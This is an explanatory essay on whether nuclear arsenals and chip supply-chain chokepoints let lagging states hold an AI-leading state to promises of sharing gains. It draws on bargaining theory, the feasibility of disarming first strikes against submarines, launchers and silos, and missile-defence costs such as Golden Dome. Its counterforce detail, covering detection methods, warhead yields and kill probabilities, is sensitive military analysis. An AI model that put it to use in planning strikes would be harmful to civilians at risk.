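# Do nuclear weapons and supply-chain control give lagging states leverage over an AI leader?

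## What counts as leverage over an AI leader, and why do promises depend on it?

One state's leverage over another is the harm it could do to the other, weighted by how likely it is to be able and willing to do it. Leverage matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because one state may get far ahead of the rest. An AI leader is a state whose AI systems are well ahead of every rival's and can be used for research, industry and war. Every state behind it is a laggard, whether or not it has nuclear weapons, makes parts the leader needs or hosts the leader's data centres. The United States and China are at the front today, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and either could end up as the leader or as a laggard.

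The leader's advantage could become very large. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could upset the balance of power between states, especially if someone builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technical progress into years or months and create enough material abundance for everyone to live better than today's billionaires. Rendall and colleagues, however, report the sceptical view that even brilliant inventions must still go through procurement and production, which are slow.

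Suppose an AI leader promises the other states a share of the gains (money, medicines, cheap energy, use of its models). The offer may be sincere, or the leader may want their chips or want them to leave its data centres alone. The lagging states accept and give up other options. Some years later, the leader makes its own chips and has a new government. If it changes its mind, no court or police force has the power to make it keep its promise.

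### The commitment problem

The standard account of why such deals fail comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war harms both sides. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. State A has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A then expects 60 from war and B expects 20. Both would do better with any division that gives A between 60 and 80, so two rational states ought to find one.

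Two sides can miss a deal that both prefer to conflict for two main reasons. One is that each side hides what it knows about its own strength and resolve. The other is a commitment problem, in which the deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it. Fearon modelled this with a state whose military power is about to rise. Once it has risen, that state will demand as much as its new strength allows, and its weaker rival will have to accept. The rival can foresee this, so it may do better by fighting while it still can, even if the rising state hands over everything in dispute today. In this model, the rival attacks more because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" than because it fears a future invasion.

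Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of war to the same source, a large and rapid shift in power, and worked out how much a rising state can credibly promise. Imagine that the two states have one pie to divide every year. The rising state can give away the whole of this year's pie. From later pies it can credibly offer only what remains after subtracting the amount it could secure for itself by force, since it would never settle for less than that. If the total comes to less than the rival can get by fighting now, the rival fights. In the simplest case, with states that care a great deal about the future, war follows when

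Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the pie that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

The more damage a war would do, the more an AI leader can credibly promise lagging states, even when nobody doubts that the leader would win. If it were certain to win without losses on any side, it could not credibly promise them any share of future wealth. If it were equally certain to win but the war would destroy 30% of what there is to share, it could credibly promise to leave them up to 30%.

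In Fearon's model, each state fully understands the other's motives and both would like to avoid war, so bad intentions play no part in this. His main historical illustration is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there whatever it had said earlier, so the promise was hardly worth making.

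Repeated dealings can't keep a leader honest if breaking a promise once would leave the laggard unable to retaliate. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation doesn't deter this, because the victim would be dead. A leader that could permanently disarm a laggard, or do without its exports for good, would be in roughly this position, unlike one that must return to the same laggard every year for parts.

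The terms of a deal can also create the problem. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says one main reason was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. A lagging state would face the same difficulty if the AI leader asked it to hand over its chip-making knowledge or dismantle weapons in return for a share of AI wealth, because the concession would remove its means of enforcing the payment. Transferring power in the other direction can be a remedy. Fearon observes that a rising state may gain by giving its rivals some of its new strength, and he interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. An AI leader could do something similar by letting other states own advanced chips outright.

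A laggard that sees no believable offer might go to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They argue that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to picture one attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they add that a state might run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it believed that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

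### When is a threat enough?

For promises about AI gains, a simpler condition than Powell's will do. Let v be what the promised share is worth to the leader, C the cost that the laggard can impose if the leader keeps the share for itself, and q the chance that the laggard can and will impose it. If only the threat holds the leader to its word, the leader keeps the promise as long as

q × C ≥ v

Suppose the promised share is worth v = 10 to the leader, and the laggard could do C = 200 of damage to the leader. If the leader puts the probability of that damage after a broken promise at q = 0.10, it expects to lose 20 by breaking the promise and 10 by keeping it, so it hands over the share. At q = 0.04, it expects to lose only 8 by breaking the promise, so it doesn't. The break-even probability is v/C, here 5%. The units are arbitrary, but all three quantities must be the leader's own estimates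 of its gains, losses and risks, so harm that would ruin the laggard but barely affect the leader counts for little.

The value of q depends on whether the threat would work and whether the laggard would carry it out. The second question can be harder, because most ways of hurting a much stronger state also hurt the state that tries them. Fearon makes this point in his model of preventive war. If the declining state could commit now to fighting later rather than giving in, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack early. So the laggard has its own commitment problem, because the leader must be able to believe its threat, just as the laggard must be able to believe the leader's promise.

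The leader acts on its own estimates of q and C, which may be wrong. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians supposed. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct the mistake because bare assertions would have persuaded nobody, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A laggard whose leverage was hidden access to the leader's computer networks would face the same dilemma. The access cannot deter the leader unless the leader knows about it, but the leader can close it once it learns where to look.

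A cautious leader might weigh a small chance of an enormous loss more heavily than its expected value, which would help the laggard. But the leader can also break its promise gradually, which hurts the laggard. Withholding a tenth of the share gains the leader only 1, but the laggard may be far less willing to do damage worth 200 over a tenth than over the whole. If q drops to 0.002 for so small a breach, the leader expects to lose only 0.4, so it withholds the tenth and can then do the same again.

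### Would abundance make promises cheaper to keep?

The engineer and futurist Eric Drexler has argued that AI could change v itself. His talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) compares rivalry when resources grow by half with rivalry when they grow a thousandfold. It assumes that people value resources roughly by their logarithm, so that each doubling brings the same benefit. Suppose two parties start with half a unit each. If the total grows by half and they split it evenly, each gains about 0.6 of a doubling, and a party that seized everything would gain one more doubling, which is more than growth had given it. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each about ten doublings, and seizing everything still adds only one. Trying to seize everything also risks a conflict in which that party could lose the ten. Drexler concludes that this risk makes trying to take everything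 worse than accepting a division that the others find reasonably fair.

Abundance can affect the condition above in two ways. When the leader promises a fixed amount, say enough to make every citizen of the poorer countries comfortable, abundance lowers v, because 10 units out of 1,000 are a much smaller sacrifice than 10 out of 100. When it promises a fixed proportion, the value of that proportion on Drexler's scale does not fall, because half of everything is always one doubling short of everything. But the leader has more to lose, so C may rise if the laggard can put those gains at risk. Either change lets weaker leverage suffice. For example, the promise that failed at q = 0.04 would hold if v fell from 10 to 8.

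A good reply is that states also compete for things AI cannot make more plentiful, and Drexler concedes part of this. His later essay of the same title (2024) allows that competition for resources is only one cause of conflict, and in the talk he said it was more challenging to preserve relative status while also mitigating oppression. States want rank, and only one can be first. They also want particular pieces of land, and security, which often means being stronger than someone else. Drexler suggested that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of plenty. He may well be right about fish and gas, but the claimants also care about sovereignty and military position there, and AI will not produce more of either. Fearon thinks territory is probably the main issue over which states fight.

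So v depends heavily on what the leader has promised. Medicines and money might cost a very rich leader almost nothing. Giving others unrestricted use of its best models, or the computing power to train rival ones, would reduce the lead that keeps it safe, and that sacrifice could remain large however rich the leader became.

A leader may keep a promise to share even without a threat, because its citizens think sharing is right, because its own laws and treaties bind its officials, or because it wants other states to trust it in later deals. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might itself let countries make binding commitments. Any of these can sustain a promise when q × C is below v, so a laggard that has lost its leverage may still receive its share, though it no longer has the means to insist on it.

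### Kinds of threat and kinds of laggard

Deterrence uses threats to stop another state from acting, and compellence uses them to make it do something or give something up. Which one a laggard needs depends on how the leader transfers a share. The laggard has to deter the leader from taking back power stations or chips it has already handed over, but has to compel it to resume annual payments if they stop. The evidence on nuclear threats suggests that deterring and compelling are different tasks.

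Threats can also work by punishment or by denial. Punishment makes the leader suffer for breaking its word, as a nuclear strike on its cities would, and counts toward C. Denial stops the leader from getting what it hoped to gain. A country that physically holds the machines producing its share might refuse to give them up, which would reduce v by making the breach worth less. Some measures do both. A supplier that stops delivering chip-making machines hurts the leader's industry now and limits the computing power it can build later.

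Lagging states start from very unequal positions. If the United States leads, China could retaliate with its large nuclear arsenal, and its own strong AI gives it some prospect of catching up. Russia also has a large arsenal, but its AI is not comparable to China's. Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have much smaller arsenals, so their leverage depends heavily on how many warheads would survive an attack.

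Other states have no nuclear weapons but control a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut off buyers. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the patterns of the most advanced chips. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, Japan supplies materials and equipment for making them, and South Korea makes the memory chips that AI processors need. Countries that host foreign data centres, among them the Gulf monarchies, have custody of machines that belong to someone else. Most states have none of these things and would have to rely on the leader's goodwill, on law and reputation, or on a coalition with better-placed states.

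Leverage depends a good deal on which country leads. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for military protection and would probably cut off an American leader only in the most extreme circumstances, so q is low however large C is. If China led, they would probably be much more willing to act, and the United States would be a lagging state with a large nuclear arsenal, advanced AI and friendly relations with most of the important suppliers.

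## Could an AI leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they are used?

A lagging state's nuclear weapons give it leverage only if some of them would survive an attack by the leader. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, therefore matters more than the number of warheads. Suppose one state keeps 1,000 warheads at bases that its enemy has mapped, while another keeps 50 on a submarine that nobody can find. A good surprise attack might destroy all 1,000 but none of the 50. Fearon makes the same point about North Korea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but that doesn't make North Korea any easier to invade as long as enough North Korean weapons would survive to retaliate.

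A disarming first strike, which destroys an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them, would remove a lagging state's nuclear leverage. According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker must keep the victim from launching its missiles as soon as it detects the attack, and must find and destroy the victim's submarines, truck-mounted launchers and underground silos. It must also stop any weapons that survive, and its leaders must be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks such an attack is physically possible but has been too expensive. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The AI leader could then afford the necessary satellites, drones and interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices for countermeasures.

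### Silos and warning time

Silos don't move, so an attacker already knows where to aim. Thick concrete used to protect them because missiles seldom landed close enough. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that better technology was removing this protection. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives a warhead from an American submarine about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. If each warhead hits or misses independently, an attacker who wanted a 99% chance of destroying one silo needed 49 warheads in 1985 and two in 2017. Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 hardened silos.

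The victim can still launch its silo-based missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes. In that time the victim's sensors must detect the attack, its leaders must decide what to do and its crews must receive the order. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, cites a 2006 estimate by Lieber and Press that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes. Jamming or hacking the command system could add to the delay.

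A lagging state can try to decide faster whether to launch, at the risk of starting a war by mistake. In 1980, a false alarm indicated that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States, and the national security adviser learned it was false about a minute before he planned to call the president. Governments that want to avoid this risk rely on mobile weapons.

### Submarines

Most nuclear states keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea in peacetime, and Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible kind, since the attacker would have only a handful of submarines to find. But the attack could fail if even one submarine escaped. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single submarine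 can carry up to 200 warheads.

Radar can't detect a submerged submarine because seawater blocks radio waves. Sound travels much further, though only at low frequencies, and the sea distorts it. Passive sonar listens for the submarine's own noise, which has to be separated from the noise of the ocean and passing ships. A better microphone doesn't help much once that background is louder than the submarine. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine, but its range is probably 50 to 100 km and the pulse reveals the searcher's position.

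The United States has overcome these obstacles before. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to bring their missiles within range. The US Navy put listening devices on their route, where a channel between warm surface water and denser water below carried sound for hundreds of miles. Aircraft and attack submarines then closed in. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Winter-Levy agrees that the navy was good at this but says it never became good enough for a disarming strike, and submarines have since become much quieter.

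Satellites might also detect submarines with radar or lidar. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a satellite's path into one sharp image, can sometimes pick up the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. It works at night and through cloud, but the wake fades when a submarine goes deeper or slows down, so a careful crew can avoid making much of one. Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, can detect a submarine that isn't moving. Pimpale puts its reach at 200 m below the surface, which includes typical operating depths, but cloud and sea ice block it. Water also absorbs light exponentially, so if one part in 10,000 survived the trip to 200 m and back, only one part in 100 million would survive the trip to 400 m and back.

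A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and instruments can measure the disturbance at close range. It weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range takes an instrument eight times as sensitive. Pimpale mentions a superconducting detector, which China developed in 2017, that could find a submarine from 6 km away. Watching 10 million square miles of ocean would take about 230,000 such detectors.

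A brief sighting of a submarine isn't much use either. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles. A submarine moving at 5 miles an hour could leave that circle in 27 minutes. After three hours it could be anywhere within 15 miles, and covering that area would take at least 45 such weapons. So the attacker has to follow each submarine until the moment of attack, and Pimpale proposes using underwater drones for this. Small drones have little endurance, their motors drown out their own sensors, and they can't easily report what they find without revealing themselves. Better AI would let them hunt with less supervision, but they would still need a quiet source of power. The Hoover Institution suggests that drones and new sensors might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, if engineers first solve substantial problems.

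AI could help more directly by fusing data, or combining many weak signals into one judgement. If an ocean is divided into a million squares and ten of them contain submarines, a sensor that wrongly flags one empty square in a thousand raises about 1,000 false alarms, far more than the number of real detections. If the searcher counts only squares that two independent sensors both flag, about one false alarm remains. But if each sensor detects a real submarine 90% of the time, both detect it only 81% of the time, so about two of the ten escape. Good software can improve on this rule by weighing faint evidence from many instruments at once. The instruments must still make different mistakes, however, and a defender can build decoys that fool several of them together.

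Specialists disagree about how much all this will achieve. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum, space-based and acoustic sensors and found that only applying AI to passive sonar offered a real improvement, and that this improvement was incremental. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. But Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, argued from first principles that it may become impossible to keep submarines hidden.

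Sanchez's findings weaken the case for Pimpale's satellites, which would have to do most of the searching, but they don't refute a forecast for the mid-2030s because Sanchez was judging the near term. Pimpale concedes that Stefanick may well be right about the general direction of the technology, but argues that AI could put one side many years ahead of the other. That is possible, though the leader would need sensors that are both far more effective and cheaper than today's.

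The answer also depends on who leads. Whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where, according to Cote (2019). American submarines are very quiet and spread out across the Atlantic and Pacific. Russia's are noisier, and Defense One (2020) reports that China's Type 094 is noisy enough for analysts to doubt that it would survive. Both countries keep their submarines in defended waters near home, which gives a hunter less sea to search but puts the hunter in danger. Pimpale finds it unclear whose submarines would be easier to hunt. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* (2025) says that no other country's submarines come near American ones in quietness and performance, so the United States would have the better starting point if it led in AI.

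### Mobile launchers

China and Russia also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which radar satellites can see directly. Commercial satellites can already image moving objects of that size, and the United States plans a satellite network to track them, with the first launches in 2028. A radar satellite now passes over a given area about once every 30 minutes, so crews can drive between shelters while none is overhead. Enough satellites would eliminate these gaps.

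In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to this kind of search, because the United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and because China displays its launchers in parades, where anyone can photograph them. Software trained on such pictures could greatly reduce the area to search. Most public studies assume that the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing the search would also reduce the area to attack.

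Hiding from these satellites can be cheap. Mountains block side-looking radar, and so does metal mesh over a road, much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Opaque cloth over the mesh blocks cameras. Pimpale estimates that a defender could build tunnels of mesh and cloth within months. The attacker might respond with lasers that detect exhaust gases leaking through the mesh, and the defender could then seal the tunnels or use electric trucks. That would be expensive and would leave the launchers in something like the fixed shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. A lagging state can also build decoys or, in a crisis, attack the satellites.

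A leader that tracked launchers secretly might strike before its rival put up the mesh. A laggard worried about this can send its launchers out of their garrisons in peacetime, though they are hard to hide on open roads without shelters. If China led and attacked the United States, it would not need to track mobile launchers, because the United States has none.

### Would a cleaner strike break the taboo?

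Greater accuracy also lets a missile destroy a silo with a less powerful warhead, which may matter to a leader reluctant to kill millions of people. The radius within which a bomb can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of the bomb's power, so a missile that lands twice as close can carry a warhead roughly one eighth as powerful. Pimpale, citing Lieber and Press, reports that 5 kilotons can destroy a hardened silo when half of a missile's warheads land within 50 m of the target, and that 0.3 kilotons would be enough with an error of 10 to 15 m. Some short- and medium-range missiles had reached 50 m accuracy by 2017, but no intercontinental ones had.

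Smaller explosions close to the ground produce much less radioactive fallout. A 1986 study of an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads predicted between 2.2 and 14.9 million deaths from fallout alone. Pimpale thinks that very accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the total to tens of thousands, a toll that states have accepted in other wars.

That estimate assumes that the attacker knows every target's location to within a few metres, as it does for silos. If it knows only that a launcher is somewhere in a valley, it must use larger warheads or many more of them, and the death toll rises again. Even with precise locations, a government would have to order the first nuclear attack since 1945, perhaps in peacetime, and a lower forecast of deaths may not persuade it to do so.

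### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Fearon doubts that any AI could make a government confident enough to attempt such an attack. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, carried out by sensors, missiles and people, and nearly all of them would have to go right the first time. A national air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators can test it and correct their mistakes, whereas no government can practise destroying a real enemy's submarines, launchers and silos all at once.

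Armed forces do test individual weapons. American guidelines quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* define a weapon's reliability as the chance that its warhead detonates at the intended place, "excluding the effects of enemy action". But an attacker planning a disarming strike needs to know much about how the enemy will act. Simulations can include the enemy's actions, but only as well as the attacker understands forces that its rival works hard to hide. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might have no way to check the claim, even if it was correct.

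The victim can also keep making its forces harder to find and hit. Fearon points out that no intelligence can predict a choice that a commander makes by tossing a coin in private. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where foreign navies can't hunt them. These states could also hide warheads on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many countermeasures, such as covering a road with netting or making launchers drive faster, need no advanced AI.

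This argument is weaker if the leader moves quickly. Pimpale guesses that a state with a large enough AI advantage could build a submarine-detection network in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years to design and build, even with extremely advanced AI. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt when the United States learned to follow its submarines. A laggard could put netting and decoys in place within months, but only if it knew it needed them. Lalwani accepts that a very fast AI takeoff could change this assessment.

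### Do the limits of computing rule it out?

Some people expect superintelligence to overcome all these difficulties. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner claims it could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure, noting that physics limits how much usable information about a submarine can pass through churning seawater, however clever the listener is. Fearon prefers to ask what AI could not do, because if people may credit it with any power that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and no defence against them.

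Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) offers the most ambitious answer. According to Fearon, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no AI could solve the sensor fusion problems involved in a successful disarming strike. Geist adds that defenders can make the task arbitrarily harder with decoys and other deception. Fearon says in one place that Geist thinks we can be certain no AI could solve these problems, but in another that the problem "may be computationally intractable, even with quantum computers".

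Results showing that a problem is intractable usually concern methods that must solve every possible case. Suppose a satellite takes two pictures of 20 similar trucks. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in one picture with those in the other, but a computer can find the best match quickly without trying them all. Matching three or more pictures at once is harder, and nobody knows a fast method that always gives the best answer. Many actual cases are still easy, though. For example, if the trucks are 10 km apart and the satellite takes a picture every minute, each truck will be close to where it was in the previous picture.

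Geist's computational argument, at least as Fearon describes it, shows that a disarming strike could be extremely difficult, especially against a defender that tries to make it so. But it doesn't prove that an AI leader could never disarm a particular rival, because an attacker has to solve only the specific case it faces and may accept an answer that is very probably right.

Missing information is harder to overcome. If a launcher and nine decoys look identical to every sensor, even a superintelligence has only a one in ten chance of picking the launcher. But the attacker could invent a sensor that tells them apart, or destroy all ten. Against 60 launchers, each with nine decoys, that would mean attacking 600 targets. Pimpale expects AI to make weapons cheap, which would partly make up for the missing information.

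### How small failures add up

Suppose a laggard has 60 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same chance p of destroying each of them. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all 60 is

p × p × … × p = p⁶⁰

With a 99% success rate against each launcher, the attacker has about a 55% chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9% rate, the chance rises to about 94%. A 99% chance of destroying them all requires a rate of about 99.98%.

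Even at 99.9%, there is nearly a 6% chance that at least one launcher survives. In the earlier example, where the promise was worth 10 to the leader and the possible damage was 200, a 5% chance of that damage was enough to make the leader keep its word. The chance of a single surviving launcher could therefore deter the leader, if its missile would get through and could do that much damage. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, describes optimists who similarly argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters.

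The calculation assumes that the attacker's successes and failures are independent, which is unlikely to be true. If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the searches are independent, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding all ten. But the submarines may share a design and patrol in similar ways. If the 50% is the chance that a new sensor works, and a working sensor reveals every submarine, the chance of finding all ten is 50%. One candidate that Pimpale mentions is a compact detector for neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits in large numbers and that no shield can stop. He calls his most optimistic version of the idea speculative and doesn't know whether it is physically possible.

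A single problem could also ruin the whole attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a problem, perhaps a software fault in every missile or a leak that lets the laggard launch first. Even if the leader would otherwise have a 99.9% chance of destroying each of the 60 launchers, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 85%, and perfect weapons could not raise it above 90%. If the attack failed this way, the leader might face the laggard's whole arsenal instead of one surviving launcher. The leader might not know how large this risk was, because tests of single missiles won't reveal a fault that appears only in the full operation.

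If a lagging state depends on one kind of nuclear weapon, a single weakness could put its whole force at risk. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, so a sensor that exposed the submarines could threaten all of them. China and Russia also have silos and mobile launchers, so a leader that found all their submarines would still have to destroy the rest.

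## Could missile defence stop the weapons that survive?

A disarming strike does not have to destroy every missile if the AI leader can shoot down the ones it misses. Suppose a lagging state has 60 missiles with one warhead each, and the leader has a 95% chance of destroying each missile on the ground. On average three survive, and the leader has only about a 5% chance of destroying all 60. If its missile defence has a 90% chance of stopping each survivor, its chance of escaping retaliation rises to about 74%. Without the first strike, the same defence would have about a 0.2% chance of stopping all 60.

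Even a poor defence could affect whether a leader keeps its promises. In the earlier example, the leader kept its promises because it faced nearly a 6% chance of retaliation, just above its break-even point of 5%. A defence that stopped only half the surviving weapons would cut that chance to about 3%, below the break-even point.

### Three chances to intercept

An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, examines how a defence might stop it in each of the three phases of its flight.

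In the terminal phase, the warhead falls back through the atmosphere. Air resistance slows light decoys more than heavy warheads, which helps the defence tell them apart. But this phase lasts less than a minute, so interceptors can protect only the area around them, and the leader would need interceptors near every city.

The midcourse phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, while the warhead coasts through space. The United States keeps interceptors for this phase in Alaska and California. These interceptors have more time, but a balloon travels as fast as a warhead in a vacuum, so a missile can release many cheap decoys alongside the real weapon. The physicists conclude that nobody has solved the problem of telling them apart. AI might help by detecting faint differences in heat or motion, if there are any.

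During the boost phase, while the rocket is still burning, its exhaust is easy to see. The missile hasn't yet released its warheads and decoys, so one hit can stop them all. But the defence has very little time. The physicists assume that North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 missile burns for about 170 seconds. The defence needs 30 seconds to detect the missile and 15 more to work out where it is going, and must hit it by about 165 seconds after launch. That leaves two minutes for the interceptor's flight, or 90 seconds if a human takes 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.

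### Why one missile could require 1,600 interceptors

Interceptors on land or at sea often can't get close enough to a rising missile in time. Interceptors in orbit can pass directly over the launch site, but they can't stay there. At about 4 km a second, an interceptor could travel roughly 500 km in two minutes. A circle of that radius covers about one part in 650 of the Earth's surface, so nearly all the interceptors are out of range at any moment. The absentee ratio is the total number of interceptors in the constellation divided by the number in range. More interceptors are needed than the circle's area suggests, because the circles must overlap to avoid gaps and each interceptor takes time to reach full speed.

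According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, reliably destroying one Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. The figure comes from the American Physical Society study, which gives a minimum of 1,600 if the system fires almost automatically.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
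|---|---:|---:|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The study also estimates that defending against four Hwasong-15s would take 1,600 interceptors, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* quotes this case. Hitchens (2003) reports that an earlier study by the society also set a minimum of 1,600, while officials claimed that 300 to 600 would be enough.

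These figures favour the defence because they assume that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures. They also leave Alaska and some northern cities unprotected. In a technical supplement, the American Physical Society (2025) says it modelled the Hwasong-18 on a generic solid-fuelled missile from the 2003 study, so the real one may burn for more or less time. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the pessimistic conclusion of the 2022 edition.

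The leader would fire only one of the 1,600 interceptors at a single missile, and others would move into the gap within about 200 seconds. The number of interceptors needed therefore depends mainly on how many missiles are launched at about the same time from the same area. This helps a leader that has already struck, because a few surviving launchers, scattered across a large country and cut off from one another, may fire one at a time. But a surviving submarine could still launch many missiles from one spot in quick succession.

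### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is trying to build such a shield. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China, now known as Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has set a more modest first goal. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing sensors and interceptors to defend against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The second stage, due by 2035, would add lasers and other new technology. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) reports that officials hope to field an early version by the end of 2027.

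Space-based interceptors are still at an early stage. Guetlein announced in August that 12 contractors had passed ground tests of components. At the end of November the Pentagon removed several of them from parts of the competition because they had not performed well enough at that first milestone, according to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but can still compete to build hardware. Flight tests begin in 2027.

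Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system broadly able to do what Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The largest item in that estimate is a layer of 7,800 interceptors in space, at an average of $22 million each, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. About a fifth would be replaced every year because satellites in low orbits last only about five years. This layer would cost $743 billion and could engage ten missiles at once. Responsible Statecraft reports that Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has estimated Golden Dome's cost at about $3.6 trillion over 20 years.

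Guetlein replies that outsiders just multiply the cost of old systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its plans, and part of the gap between their estimates is probably because the Pentagon plans a smaller system. Guetlein has also told Congress that nobody yet knows whether industry can build the space interceptors affordably in large numbers, and that he won't order production if it can't. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that even the CBO's system would be "overwhelmed by a full-scale attack" from a major power. It would have its best chance against Russia or China after a disarming strike had left them with very few missiles.

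Congress may slow Golden Dome. Giltner reports in *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* that Senate appropriators cut the 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion. But the deputy director told DefenseScoop that work was continuing with money from 2026 (*CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

### Could AI make interceptors cheaper than missiles?

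The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defence loses at these prices, because the laggard can add missiles for a tenth of what the leader pays to stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the leader can add interceptors for a tenth of what the laggard pays per missile.

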